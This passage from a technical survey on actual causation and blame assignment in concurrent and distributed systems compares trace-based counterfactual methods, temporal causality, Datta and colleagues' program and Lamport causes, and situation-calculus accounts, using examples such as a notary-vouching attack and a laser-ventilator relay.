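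A coordinator reads a patient's blood oxygen level and controls a laser scalpel and a ventilator, which must not both be on because a laser in concentrated oxygen can start a fire. If the oxygen level is at or above a threshold, the coordinator switches the laser on and the ventilator off. Each instruction passes through two relays before reaching its device. In the recorded run, the level is 98 and the threshold is 95, so the coordinator correctly sends "on" to the laser and "off" to the ventilator. But the first relay on each line reverses the instruction. The safety property in this example concerns only the laser, which should be on but is off.

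Now suppose we suspect the faulty ventilator relay. Had it worked, it would have passed on "off". But the second ventilator relay is not faulty, so it must keep its recorded input, which was "on". No trace meets both conditions. Under the test, the suspected relay is to blame if the laser failure is absent from every trace in which that relay works. Since there are no such traces, this holds automatically, and the analysis blames the relay for a failure on a line it isn't connected to.

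The notaries' vote has the same problem. The user is honest and its record contains the first notary's lie, so no trace where that notary tells the truth can fit the record. Each notary therefore counts as a necessary cause by itself, and would even if the user's program ignored that notary's answer.

The remedy in *Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* is a different set of rules for reconstructing traces:

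- A non-faulty component keeps its recorded output if its input is unchanged. If its input changes, it may produce any output that its specification allows for the new input.
- A suspected component behaves correctly.
- A faulty component that is not under suspicion repeats its recorded output, whatever its input.

Correcting the ventilator relay now changes what the next relay receives, and the laser stays off. Only the laser relay is to blame. In the notaries' vote, the rules return the three pairs.

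Specifications often allow several outputs for one input, so a single set of suspects can lead to many reconstructed traces. Wang and colleagues define *p*(*I*) as the fraction of these traces in which the failure disappears. A set with *p* > 0 is a contributory cause, but they assign blame only if *p* = 1, and only to the smallest sets that reach it. This condition translates directly into logic. If $\psi_I$ is a formula that describes all the reconstructed traces and φ is the safety property, then *I* meets it exactly when

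$$\psi_I \wedge \neg\varphi$$

has no solution. Standard solvers can check this, although the problem is coNP-complete even for simple Boolean specifications, and the method as implemented tries every subset of the faulty components.

### How far a fault spreads

The relay example has one round of inputs and outputs. In a longer recording, a fault can affect other components at different times, so the analyst must decide how much of each record is still usable after the correction. In *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*, Gössler and Le Métayer (2013) base this decision on Lamport's happens-before relation. They discard everything that a suspect's fault could have influenced (its "cone of influence") and replace it with correct behaviour.

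Discarding the whole cone of steps that follow a fault avoids contradictions, but it may remove more than necessary, since a step can follow a fault without depending on it. The cone may also contain other components' faults, and if the analyst erases those too, the failure may disappear for reasons unrelated to the suspect. This problem is worst in systems with clocks. If a model represents the passing of time as a step that all components take together, the first tick after a fault connects the fault to everything that follows.

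*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) estimates the affected part more tightly. Its specifications are timed automata, which are state machines with clocks that restrict when each step may occur. In the first example, three processes share a resource that only one may hold at a time. The second process may take it only between times 3 and 4, and the third only from time 7. In the recorded run, the first process takes the resource at time 1, and the second takes it too early, at time 2, just before the first releases it. The third also takes it too early, at time 6, but the resource is free by then.

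Changing only the second process's trace, so that the process takes the resource at time 3, makes that trace contradict the resource's own trace, which still shows the access at time 2. The method therefore has three steps.

1. For each suspect, find the critical prefix, the longest initial stretch of its trace that its specification allows.
2. For every component, find the unaffected prefix $tr_i^*$, the longest initial stretch that could still have occurred if the suspects had not gone wrong.
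3. Form the set *CS*(*I*) of counterfactual traces. Each component starts with its unaffected prefix and continues according to its specification. If the prefix already contains a fault, the component stops there.

The suspects are a cause if

$$CS(I) \subseteq P$$

If the second process is the suspect, the unaffected part of the resource's trace ends at time 2, before the early access. In every counterfactual trace, the second process waits until time 3 or later, when the resource is free, so the second process is a cause. If the third process is the suspect, the resource's trace remains valid until time 6, so the clash at time 2 remains and the third process is not a cause.

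Gössler and Aştefănoaei prove that every cause contains at least one faulty component and that every failure has a cause. They also built a tool and tried it on a model of a pacemaker with seven components. One timer sent a pulse to the atrium 200 milliseconds after the last beat of the ventricle, short of the 850-millisecond minimum, and another failed to send a signal. The tool identified only the first timer as a cause, because the early pulse did not depend on the other timer's fault. Analyzing the first timer took about 13 seconds. In a model of a chemical reactor with seven control rods, two rods and the controller violated their specifications, and the tool ruled out one of those two rods as a cause.

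### What would the adversary have done?

So far we have left the adversary out of the notary example. If we include it and define the failure as the adversary being listed in the server's access table, both repairs give odd results.

The method of Gössler and Aştefănoaei comes first, with the first notary as the only suspect. The user's trace is unaffected until it receives that notary's answer. The adversary's trace is unaffected only until it sends its false key, because everything it did later required the password. From there on, no component commits a new fault, so the user still finds a majority and sends the password, but the adversary does not use it. The break-in no longer occurs, which makes the first notary a cause by itself. The same reasoning applies to each of the other two notaries.

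The opposite problem arises in *A Causality Analysis Framework for Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, where Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013) extend their earlier rules to sequences of timed events. Under these rules, a faulty component that is not under suspicion still sends everything it sent in the recorded run. Suppose we correct all three notaries. The user then rejects the key and does not reveal its password, but the adversary still sends that password to the server because the message is in the record. The break-in still happens, so no set of notaries counts as a cause.

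In *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu present a framework for systems whose components interact repeatedly. The framework has an explicit parameter for assumptions about faulty components, and they study two such fault models. Dimitrova (2019) summarised the framework in an extended abstract.

- **F1.** A faulty component repeats its recorded misbehaviour only as long as it receives its recorded inputs. If they change, it behaves correctly.
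- **F2.** After its first fault, a component may also repeat its recorded outputs regardless of its inputs.

F1 gives the expected answer for the notaries. If only one of them tells the truth, the user can still send the adversary the same message as in the recorded run, so the attack can go ahead. If two tell the truth, that message never arrives and the attack stops. Under F2, the adversary can again send a password it never received, so correcting the notaries does not stop the attack.

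F1 works here because the adversary needed one particular message. A more resourceful adversary might have tried a different attack after the user refused, and neither model includes that possibility. Dimitrova and colleagues acknowledge that both models are imperfect but see little alternative when the analyst has only specifications and one trace.

The framework also provides a common notation for necessary and sufficient causes. For a set of components *C* and the rest, $\bar C$, the two tests are

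$$\mathrm{Repair}(C) \parallel \mathrm{Feasible}(\bar C) \subseteq \varphi \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Feasible}(C) \parallel \mathrm{Repair}(\bar C) \not\subseteq \varphi$$

Repair contains the correct continuations from the point where any component first went wrong. Feasible adds the faulty behaviour that the chosen fault model allows. A set of components is "fault mitigation-capable" if its correct behaviour would have prevented the failure whatever the others did within the fault model. It is "fault manifesting" if its faults can produce a failure even when all other components behave correctly. Dimitrova and colleagues use these names to keep the analysis of traces separate from the philosophy of causation.

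In the main example, three devices share a battery and may together draw at most 31 units per step. If another device exceeds its allowance, the third must draw that much less in the next step. The second device draws 18 units instead of 12. The third should then drop from 7 units to 1 but stays at 7, and in the next step the total reaches 33. Correct behaviour by either the second or the third device would have kept the total within the limit, so each is mitigation-capable. Neither fault alone would have broken the limit, so only the two devices together are fault manifesting.

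F2 allows more faulty behaviour than F1, so the mitigation test is harder to pass under F2. Any set that passes under F2 also passes under F1, but the pairs of notaries show that the reverse is false. Dimitrova and colleagues argue that the right definition depends on its use. Someone deciding liability needs a strict test that gives high confidence, whereas an engineer looking for bugs can accept a looser one.

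An analyst who can obtain a faulty component has less need to guess how it would behave. In *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis*, Wang, Geoffroy and colleagues (2015) run such components in isolation on the corrected inputs and use the actual outputs. They also use the 2010 paper's notion of horizontal causes, in which one component's fault causes another's. If *A* and *B* together caused a failure but *A*'s fault also caused *B*'s, they can drop *B* from the verdict. This seems fair when *B* broke its specification only because *A* fed it bad data, though *A*'s supplier might reply that the customer should have chosen a sturdier device than *B*.

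### Requirements for counterfactual executions

Each of these methods fixed a fault that someone had found in an example. *Fault Ascription in Concurrent Systems* (Gössler and Stefani, 2016) and the later *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020) instead state formal constraints that any counterfactual builder, an operator that constructs counterfactual executions, should satisfy. Gössler and colleagues report in their 2017 paper on first principles that the 2016 constraints are enough to guarantee correctness and completeness. A designer with a new way of editing traces can therefore check it against the constraints without waiting for the next counterexample.

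The executions in this work are configuration structures. A configuration is a set of events that can have happened by some point, and the structure lists the possible configurations without forcing unrelated events into an order. For the first two notaries' database lookups, the configurations are

$$\varnothing, \quad \{\text{lookup}_1\}, \quad \{\text{lookup}_2\}, \quad \{\text{lookup}_1, \text{lookup}_2\}$$

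An ordinary trace would have to put one lookup first. Researchers call a model that doesn't impose such an order "truly concurrent". The 2020 framework also covers partial observations and observations made in different places, so it suits distributed systems, which may not have a single complete log.

The guarantees are weaker than their names suggest. In the 2014 paper, they require only that every cause contain a fault and every failure have a cause, so a rule that always blamed all the faulty components together would satisfy both. Gössler and colleagues concede that the existing sets of axioms capture only basic properties of counterfactual reasoning, and they would add further requirements. For example, replacing a subsystem with one that behaves identically in every context should not change the verdict, and an analyst should be able to find causes in a small abstract model and trace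 them to the implementation.

### Causes that extend over time

All the definitions above return sets of components. A separate line of work, which began with *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022), returns properties instead. A reactive system continually receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly forever. The cause is a property of the system's input sequence, and the effect is a property of its output sequence.

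For example, suppose a server grants access one step after every request, requests arrive at every step, and we want to know why the server grants access infinitely often. No finite set of requests is a cause, because the server would still grant access infinitely often without them. The cause is the property "requests arrive infinitely often", which no finite list of events can express.

A property *C* of the inputs is a temporal cause of an effect *E* on an observed run if it meets three conditions, which *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) describes as closely mirroring those of Halpern and Pearl. Both *C* and *E* must hold on the observed run. The effect must be avoidable on the runs that violate *C* but are otherwise as close as possible to the observed one. No stronger property may meet the first two conditions. The analyst chooses the similarity relation that defines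 closeness. Under a common choice, one run is closer than another if the inputs it changes are a subset of those that the other changes.

For the notaries' vote, we can treat the three answers as inputs to the user's program. With the subset relation, the cause of the user accepting the key is the property "at least two notaries vouch for it". This one property replaces the three pairs and describes the rule by which the lies took effect.

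Checking whether a proposed property is a cause reduces to model checking, the automatic comparison of a system with a formal specification, but finding a cause is harder. An early algorithm handled only a small class of effects. Later work extended this to ω-regular effects, which a finite automaton can recognise on infinite sequences. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* proves that, for some classes of property, if the effect belongs to the class then so does its cause. For instance, if the effect is that something happens at some point, such as a stranger gaining access, a finite sequence of inputs can establish its cause.

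These methods need a model of the whole system, whereas methods based on component traces need only specifications and a log. The whole-system methods also do not separate faulty inputs from correct ones, so an analyst must still compare the cause with the parties' norms to assign blame.

In the newest work in this line, *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026), Frenkel and Rutman Moshe return to the distinction between sufficient and necessary causes and adapt two notions from research on explaining neural networks. A sufficient reason is a part of the input that guarantees the outcome whatever the rest of the input is, and a contrastive explanation is a part whose change could have altered the outcome. The middle and right-hand columns of the table above show the smallest sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, respectively, for the notaries' vote. They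 extend both notions to properties over time and demonstrate them with a prototype.

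## Whole programs as causes, January 2015

In the trace-based methods, the analyst has only specifications and a recording, and so has to guess what the adversary would have done if the user had refused the key. In *Programs as Actual Causes*, Datta and colleagues assume that the analyst also has the programs the parties ran, which makes the guess unnecessary. The adversary's program waits at line 3 for the encrypted password, so if the user never sends it, the adversary never contacts the server.

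The paper also treats whole programs, rather than events, as causes. A party to a protocol chooses a program, and its messages then follow from that program and from whatever it receives. Datta and colleagues want to hold parties accountable for this choice. In their airline example, replacing the worn component may take many steps, but the maintenance staff had a single choice about whether to do the job. Working with programs also rules out some impossible interventions that the structural equations allow, such as a received message that nobody sent. If the analyst replaces a notary's program, the notary's messages change with it.

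### The five conditions

The definition starts from a violation structure, which lists what the analyst needs to know: the parties *I*, their initial data Σ, the programs *A* they ran, their norms *N*, the recorded trace *t*, and the set $\varphi_V$ of traces that violate the security property. A set of suspects *X* must meet five conditions.

1. **Occurrence.** The violation happened: $t \in \varphi_V$.
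2. **Necessity.** If every party runs its norm, no possible trace is a violation.
3. **Closure.** If a suspect exchanged a message with another party in the log, that party is a suspect too.
4. **Sufficiency.** If the suspects run their actual programs and everyone else runs its norm, every trace consistent with the log is a violation.
5. **Minimality.** No proper subset of *X* meets the other conditions.

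The occurrence and necessity conditions do not refer to the suspects. Necessity tests the protocol, and it matches Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet's assumption that the component specifications form a sound design. If the server's norm were to admit anyone who asked, honest parties could produce a violation by themselves. Necessity would then fail and no program would count as a cause, which seems right because the fault would lie with the protocol's designer.

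Sufficiency depends on what "consistent with the log" means. Write $l|_i$ for the projection of a log *l* to party *i*, which keeps only the entries that mention *i*. Consistency then compares projections. A log *l′* is consistent with *l* for the suspects *X* if

$$\forall i \in X: \quad l|_i \text{ is a prefix of } l'|_i$$

So each suspect must repeat its recorded steps in the same order, exchanging messages with the same partners at the same lines, and may then continue running. The contents of the messages can change, and so can the order of steps that are not related by happens-before.

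Datta and colleagues explain why the comparison needs to be this strict. If each party only had to execute the same lines as before, its messages could reach different partners or arrive in a different order. The violation might then not recur, and the analyst would miss a cause. If the whole log had to recur in its exact order, chance differences in scheduling would affect the verdict.

With consistency defined, sufficiency becomes a statement about sets of traces. Let $A_X(i)$ be $A(i)$ for suspects and $N(i)$ for everyone else. If *T* is the set of traces that start from $\langle I, A_X, \Sigma\rangle$ and have consistent logs, the condition is

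$$T \subseteq \varphi_V$$

The norms determine which alternatives to the actual behaviour count, as normality rankings do for Halpern. They leave the analyst less freedom than rankings do, because the protocol's designer wrote them before anything went wrong. They also contain less information, since a norm separates correct behaviour from everything else but doesn't rank one deviation as stranger than another.

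### Six parties in the first stage

In the notary attack, occurrence holds because entry 20 puts the adversary in the access table. Necessity requires the norms to be safe however the network delivers messages, since any waiting party can pick up any message. The norms are safe because the server enters a name only if the password sent with it is correct. When everyone follows the norms, only the user sends that password, and the user's program always sends it with the user's own name.

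To apply closure, we can start with the server, whose table records the break-in. The server exchanged messages with the adversary, so the adversary is a suspect. The adversary exchanged messages with the user, and the user exchanged messages with all three notaries. Starting from any other party leads to the same six.

Since every party is now a suspect, none is replaced with a norm. Every consistent trace repeats the whole log, including entry 20, so sufficiency holds. Minimality also holds, because any smaller nonempty group would separate two parties that exchanged a message. The empty set would mean that every party ran its norm, and the necessity condition already rules out a violation in that case.

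The first stage therefore cannot distinguish one party from another when a chain of messages connects all the parties in a log. Closure then allows only one non-empty set of suspects, which contains every party, and the conditions show only that a violation happened and that the norms alone could not have produced it.

### Three causes in the second stage

In the second stage, the analyst replaces a suspect program with a stand-in that takes part in the same exchanges but sends arbitrary values. If the violation recurs whatever those values are, the original program was not needed for the violation and is removed from the suspects. The smallest sets of programs that remain are the causes.

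When a stand-in replaces the third notary, it supplies the last of the three answers that the user's program waits for. The first two notaries still vouch for the false key, so the user finds a majority whatever the stand-in answers. The rest of the attack then runs as recorded, and the violation recurs.

None of the remaining five can be replaced as well:

| Also replaced | Why the break-in may not recur |
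|---|---|
| First or second notary | Both arbitrary answers may name the true owner, and the user's check then fails |
| User | The adversary may receive something other than the password, and the server's check then fails |
| Adversary | The message to the server may contain a wrong password, or the user's name in place of the adversary's |
| Server | The stand-in exchanges messages but does not enter anyone in the access table |

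The adversary, user, server and first two notaries are therefore a joint cause. By symmetry, Datta and colleagues obtain three independent causes, each made up of the adversary, user, server and two notaries. Each notary belongs to two of the three causes.

The stand-in also fixes a problem with the but-for test, whose result for a notary depended on whether the analyst replaced its lie with the truth or with silence. A stand-in always answers, so the user never gets stuck. If the third notary had told the truth while the other two lied, it would not belong to any cause, but under the equations that allowed for a missing answer, its truthful answer was a cause of the break-in.

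The sets of notaries match the smallest sufficient causes found by the trace-based method, and they continue to match if the user's rule changes.

### What closure costs

Closure keeps every suspect together with every program it exchanged messages with, which prevents contradictions between the log and the corrected system. Suppose the analyst dropped closure and tried to replace the third notary with its norm in the first stage. The log contains the entry ⟨⟨Notary3, 2⟩, ⟨User, 8⟩⟩, in which line 2 of this lying notary's program sends its answer. In the norm, line 2 is the database lookup, and line 3 sends the answer. No trace of the corrected system could contain the recorded entry, so *T* would be empty and sufficiency would hold automatically. The same kind of contradiction led the 2010 rules to assign blame to a ventilator relay for a failure of the laser.

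An analyst could instead relax the comparison to ignore line numbers and require only the exchange to match. But then replacing the user or the server with its norm would change nothing, since both already run their norms. If every run continued to its end, minimality would remove them, leaving the adversary and two notaries. That would suit someone looking for culprits, but it would omit two programs that the attack needed.

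The drawback of closure is that it ignores what a message contained and when the parties exchanged it. In an appendix, Datta and colleagues add a second server, a fourth notary and another user, who communicate only with one another. Closure correctly leaves this group out, but one harmless message between the groups would have made closure include all three.

The cluttered version of the attack includes such a message, from the second user to the server, so closure makes the second user a suspect. It then adds the third user, who followed its norm and exchanged messages only with the second. Their exchange may even take place after the break-in, too late to have contributed to it. On a real server, closure could make every customer who logged in that day a suspect.

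The second stage should clear these bystanders, because the violation recurs whatever values they send. The final verdict is then correct, but the first stage has not narrowed the search. Eight suspects form 255 non-empty groups to consider, compared with 63 for six, and each further bystander roughly doubles the number.

### What changed in May

On 6 May 2015, Datta and colleagues replaced the January paper with a notice pointing to an updated version. The new definition keeps the two stages but changes what happens in each.

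| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| What can be a cause | Whole programs | Individual program actions; a program is a cause if one of its actions is |
| First stage | Closure, with norms for everyone outside the suspected set | A minimal initial part of the log that suffices for the violation |
| Second stage | Arbitrary values for everything a party sends | Arbitrary values for single actions |
| Use of norms | Needed to find causes | Needed only to assign blame |
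| Existence of a cause | No general proof | Proved for safety properties that do not depend on the order of unrelated steps |

Necessity remains in the May paper as a requirement that norms must meet before anyone uses them to assign blame. The change also separates two questions that the January version combined, so an analyst can find out what produced a violation without first deciding what the parties should have done.

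For the cluttered log, the new definition gives the same three sets of programs that the old one gave for the six-party log. It also shows an investigator which of a party's steps mattered. The revision drops the simple idea that a party is accountable for the program it chose, although the analyst can still recover the list of programs from the list of actions.

### Programs as causes in the situation calculus

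Seven years later, researchers in a different field also treated whole programs as causes. In *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski (2022) describe their account as the first to investigate programs as actual causes. For comparison, they cite only work by Datta and colleagues on program steps, not the withdrawn January version.

They use the situation calculus, a logical language in which all change results from named actions and a situation is a history of actions. An earlier definition in this language, by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski, looks for the action that made an effect true for good. It then works backwards to the actions that made that one possible or gave it its effect. Banihashemi and colleagues extend the idea to a sequence of programs $\delta_1; \ldots; \delta_n$ that run one after another and may make choices that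 nobody recorded. A program $\delta_{i+1}$ is a primary weak potential cause of an effect ψ if at least one execution of the sequence satisfies

$$\neg\psi[s_i] \;\wedge\; Do(\delta_{i+1}, s_i, s_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \forall s'\,\big(s_{i+1} \le s' \le s_n \supset \psi[s']\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation before the program runs, $s_{i+1}$ the situation after it, and $s_n$ the end of the sequence. In words, the effect is false before the program runs, true afterwards, and stays true. Earlier programs that enabled the primary cause are also weak potential causes. A cause is strong if every execution of the program produces the effect, though the paper leaves a full treatment of strong causes to later work.

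In one example, a robot updates its software, drives to an emergency and runs a rescue program that either clears rubble or evacuates people. The rescue program is only a weak potential cause of the rubble being cleared, because it might have evacuated people instead. It is a strong cause of the broader effect that the robot did one or the other. The drive is also a cause, since the robot has to be at the site to help, but the software update is not.

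The main results relate causes in an abstract model to causes in a more detailed one. If the abstract model treats "rescue" as a single action and that action is the primary cause, then under certain assumptions the program that implements it is the only primary cause in the detailed model. One assumption is that effects do not switch off and on again while a program runs. Otherwise, a later program that switched an effect off and on again would count as the cause instead. An investigator could therefore analyse a long log at the level of whole tasks and look inside only the relevant programs.

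This account is less suited to the notaries, whose programs run at the same time as the user's. We can still apply the definition for single actions to their answers in the order they arrived. The user can send the password only when all three answers have arrived and at least two of them vouch for the key. The third answer makes this condition true, and working backwards adds the second and then the first, so all three notaries are in one chain of causes. A truthful first answer would also be included, because the user was waiting for it and the definition has no stage that separates an answer's arrival from its content.

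It has no counterfactual test either. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, provide one. They delete an initial stretch of the action history, and any later actions this makes impossible, then check whether the effect still occurs. They suggest that the method could be useful for robot programs, but the causes it identifies are sequences of actions rather than whole programs.

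Other successors keep the uncertainty about unrecorded choices but again treat single actions as causes. Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues, in *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains*, consider an agent that knows what it did but not how its environment responded. An action is certainly a cause of an effect if it is a cause in every execution that ends with the effect, and possibly a cause if it is one in at least one of those executions. In their example, a robot crosses two risky locations and is later found to be vulnerable to interference. The move to the first location is certainly a cause, because the robot either became vulnerable there or had to pass through it to reach the second location, where it became vulnerable. The move to the second location is only possibly a cause. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) extend this account in *Reasoning About Actual Causes in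 Nondeterministic Domains*. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) defines causes for systems that also change continuously, but it still selects them from a single sequence of actions and does not allow two actions to happen at once.

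## The smallest part of a log that suffices for the violation, May 2015

Datta and colleagues presented the revised definition at the Computer Security Foundations Symposium in 2015. In the first stage, they look for a smallest initial part of the log that is enough for the violation, which they call a Lamport cause. Every party keeps the program it actually ran throughout this stage.

### What the log records

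The May paper gives the small programming language a precise grammar. A program is an expression *e* built from actions α:

$$\alpha ::= \zeta(t) \mid \mathrm{send}(t) \mid \mathrm{recv}() \qquad\qquad e ::= t \mid (b : x = \alpha);\, e \mid \mathrm{assert}(t);\, e$$

Here *t* is a term (such as a key or a message), ζ is a local function (such as encryption), *b* is a line number, and *x* stores the action's result for later lines. A receive returns the message, a send always returns 0, and an assert checks its term.

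The rule for communication applies when one party is at a send line and another is at a receive line, and it moves both on in a single step. A sender therefore waits for a receiver, and vice versa.

A local step by party *i* at line *b* is still labeled ⟨*i*, *b*⟩, and an exchange is still labeled with a pair of these. Checks now have a silent label, ε, which the log omits. The user's majority check and the server's password check therefore leave no entries, so the log of the original notary attack has 18 entries instead of 20. The second user's exchanges with the server and the third user add two entries each, for a total of 22.

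Datta and colleagues say their definition is general enough for any system of interacting agents whose steps can happen in different orders. For a language with loops or branches, though, they would have to change some of the supporting definitions, including the projection of a log.

### Cutting each party's record at its own point

The revised definition again compares projections $l|_i$, the entries that mention party *i*, but it does so for every party and not only for suspects. A log *l′* is a projected prefix of *l*, written $l' \le_p l$, if

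$$\forall i \in I: \quad l'|_i \text{ is a prefix of } l|_i$$

where *I* is the set of all parties. An ordinary prefix cuts the log at one moment for everybody. A projected prefix can stop early for one party and late for another, but it cannot separate the two sides of an exchange, because their shared label appears in both projections. If it contains a step, it also contains everything that happened before that step. Unrelated steps may appear in a different order from the one in *l*.

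"Before" covers slightly more here than in the original definition. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) treats sending and receiving as separate events, so a message can only carry influence from the sender to the receiver. When the two form one step, the sender's next line also has to wait until the receiver is ready. Everything the receiver did to get ready therefore comes before that line, even if the sender learned nothing from it.

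Some properties depend on the order of unrelated steps, and the definition leaves these out. Two traces with the same starting point are reordering-equivalent, written $t_1 \sim t_2$, if

$$\forall i \in I: \quad \log(t_1)|_i = \log(t_2)|_i$$

So each party does the same things with the same partners in the same order, and the traces differ only in how the scheduler interleaved them. A property *P* is reordering-closed if

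$$t \in P \;\text{ and }\; t \sim t' \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; t' \in P$$

The notary protocol's property is reordering-closed because it concerns only the names in the server's access table. Those names depend on what the server did and received, which is the same in reordering-equivalent traces.

### The two conditions

Let *t* be a trace that starts from the parties' actual programs and data, $\mathcal C_0 = \langle I, \mathcal A, \Sigma\rangle$, and violates the property. Let $\varphi_V$ be the set of violations. A projected prefix *l* of log(*t*) is a Lamport cause if it meets two conditions.

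1. **Sufficiency.** Every trace that contains *l* is a violation:

$$T = \{\, t' \mid t' \text{ starts from } \mathcal C_0 \text{ and } l \le_p \log(t') \,\}, \qquad T \subseteq \varphi_V$$

2. **Minimality.** No proper prefix of *l* satisfies the sufficiency condition.

*T* always contains the recorded trace, so sufficiency can never hold merely because no trace fits, as it could under the 2010 rules.

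In the minimality condition, "prefix" has to mean a projected prefix with at least one entry fewer. An ordinary prefix can only drop entries from the end of the log. If the third user's exchange came before the break-in, an ordinary prefix could not remove the exchange without also removing the break-in, so the third user's steps would stay in the cause. Datta and colleagues state that these steps drop out of the cause however the scheduler interleaved the log, which is true only if "prefix" means a projected prefix.

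### Too loose and too tight

Datta and colleagues again choose a rule between a loose one and a tight one. The loose rule would only require each party to execute the same lines as before. For example, a server might receive a name at line 1, give that person access at line 2, and receive and ignore a second name at line 3. In the recorded run, a stranger's message arrives at line 1 and the owner's at line 3. If the two messages trade places, everyone still executes the same lines, but the owner gets the access and no violation occurs. Under the loose rule, even the complete log would therefore not be sufficient for the violation, and the violation would have no cause.

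The projected prefix avoids this because the label that pairs the stranger's message with line 1 must recur. The Lamport cause consists of that exchange and the server's line 2, without the owner's message.

The tight rule would require the exact recorded order, so the smallest sufficient part would be everything in the log up to the violation, including unrelated events. In the cluttered notary log, the third user would be part of the cause if the scheduler ran that user's exchange before the break-in, but not if it ran the exchange afterwards. An investigator could not defend that difference, because every party would have acted the same way in both cases.

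### What the sufficiency test amounts to

Since every party keeps its program, the traces in *T* can differ from the recorded one in only two ways. Unrelated steps may come in a different order, and anything the programs allow may follow once the steps in *l* have happened.

Any finite run counts as a trace, so one member of *T* executes *l* and then stops. If *l* is sufficient, this trace must be a violation. The converse also holds for reordering-closed safety properties, because once such a property has failed, neither continuing the run nor reordering unrelated steps can undo the failure. For these properties, *l* is therefore sufficient exactly when the property has failed by the end of *l*.

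This makes the answer easy to work out when the property fails at one particular step *e*, such as the server entering the adversary in its table. A projected prefix without *e* has not failed yet. One with *e* must include everything that happened before *e*. The Lamport cause therefore consists of the entries

$$\{\, e' \mid e' = e \;\text{ or }\; e' \rightarrow e \,\}$$

where → is happens-before. Gössler and Le Métayer had followed the same relation forwards from a fault, to find what the fault could have affected. Here the analyst follows it backwards from the violation.

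A Lamport cause is only as informative as the happens-before relation, so it includes many steps that could have affected the violation but didn't. In an example from Datta and colleagues, the property forbids anyone to send the value 1, and a program sets *x* to 1, *y* to 2 and *z* to 3, then sends *x*. The Lamport cause contains all four lines, although the assignments to *y* and *z* didn't contribute to the violation.

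The test trims the log without changing how any program behaves. It therefore cannot show whether the adversary would have got in if a notary had told the truth, which makes it very different from the but-for test. Datta and colleagues mention an earlier definition of accountability, by Barth and colleagues, that also used happens-before, and they count their minimality check as one of their refinements of it.

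The trimming is reliable at least for ruling steps out. If a step appears in no Lamport cause, no information can have flowed from it to the violation, so an investigator can set it aside.

Finding this part of the log also takes little computation if the analyst can tell whether the property has failed after a given set of steps. The analyst goes backwards through the log once, keeping any entry that a kept entry depends on and removing any other entry if the violation remains without it. An entry that is needed when tested will still be needed after others are removed, so the analyst never has to test it again. The cluttered log therefore requires at most 22 tests, compared with the 255 groups of suspects in January.

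### Two servers that leak the same file

A violation can have more than one Lamport cause. Suppose two backup servers, East and West, each hold a customer's file, and each runs a one-line program that posts the file on its own public page. The property is that the file never appears on a public page. The log is

$$\langle \text{East}, 1\rangle,\; \langle \text{West}, 1\rangle$$

East's step is sufficient by itself, since the file is public in every trace that contains it. It is also minimal, because the only smaller part is the empty log, and a trace that stops before anyone posts is not a violation. The same argument applies to West's step, so there are two independent Lamport causes, each with one step.

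Small changes to the example give different answers:

| Change | Lamport causes |
|---|---|
| None | East's post; West's post |
| Each server posts half of a secret key, and the property fails only when both halves are public | Both posts together |
| East posts the file and then sends West a message, and West waits for the message before posting | East's post |

In the second row, the property depends on two steps, so the cause is both steps and everything that came before either. In the third row, West's post has East's post in its past, so any part of the log that contains West's post also contains East's and is larger than necessary. The cause therefore excludes West, although West also published the file and would have done so even if East had sent the message without posting anything.

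This is partly justified, since the file was already public when West acted, but a customer who wants to know everyone who leaked the file would get an incomplete list. Stating a separate property for each page fixes this by giving each leak its own Lamport cause.

Researchers who monitor distributed systems call a set of steps a consistent cut if it includes everything that came before each of its members, so a Lamport cause is a smallest consistent cut at which the property has failed. *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (Chase and Garg, 1995) studies how to find cuts at which some condition holds. For a class of conditions that the paper calls linear, one of these cuts is the least, meaning that all the others contain it, and an efficient method finds it. For other conditions there may be no least cut, as with East and West, where neither server's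 post contains the other's.

They also prove that detecting whether a condition ever held is NP-complete in general. Detecting safety violations avoids this difficulty because they are permanent, so a violation that occurred at any cut is still there at the end of the log.

### Why a Lamport cause always exists

The first half of the May paper's existence theorem concerns Lamport causes.

**Theorem.** If a property is reordering-closed and a safety property, every violation of it has a Lamport cause.

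The proof takes a violation *t* and finds a sufficient part of its log.

1. Because the property is a safety property, *t* has a finite prefix $t_0$ that no continuation can rescue. Let $l = \log(t_0)$. An ordinary prefix is also a projected prefix, so $l \le_p \log(t)$.
2. Take any trace *t′* from the same starting point with $l \le_p \log(t')$. For each party, the record in *t′* begins with that party's part of *l* and goes on with some remainder $l'_i$:

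$$\log(t')|_i = l|_i \cdot l'_i$$

3. Collect the remaining steps of *t′*, in the order in which they occurred, into a sequence *t″*, and run them after $t_0$ to get $s = t_0 \cdot t''$. This is possible because $t_0$ contains the same early steps as *t′*, so each later step finds what it needs.
4. The trace *s* is a violation, since it continues $t_0$.
5. Every party has the same record in *s* as in *t′*, so $s \sim t'$. Because the property is reordering-closed, *t′* is a violation too.

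So every trace that contains *l* is a violation, which means *l* meets the sufficiency condition. Because *l* is finite, an analyst who keeps removing entries while the rest stays sufficient must eventually reach a minimal sufficient part, which is a Lamport cause.

The proof uses safety to find a point by which the violation has occurred, and closure under reordering to move the steps of *l* to the front of *t′*.

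### Races and endless waits

If a property isn't closed under reordering, a violation of it may have no Lamport cause. Suppose the property is that no payment comes before its approval. One clerk's program approves a payment and another's makes it, with no message between them, and in the recorded run the payment comes first. The complete log is not sufficient for the violation, because the same two steps in the other order are harmless. The payment alone isn't sufficient either, since a trace that contains it may also contain an earlier approval. The violation depends on the order of the steps, which a set of steps doesn't specify. Datta and colleagues accept that the global order may be the cause in a race like this, and that analysing races may be useful in practice, but they exclude such properties.

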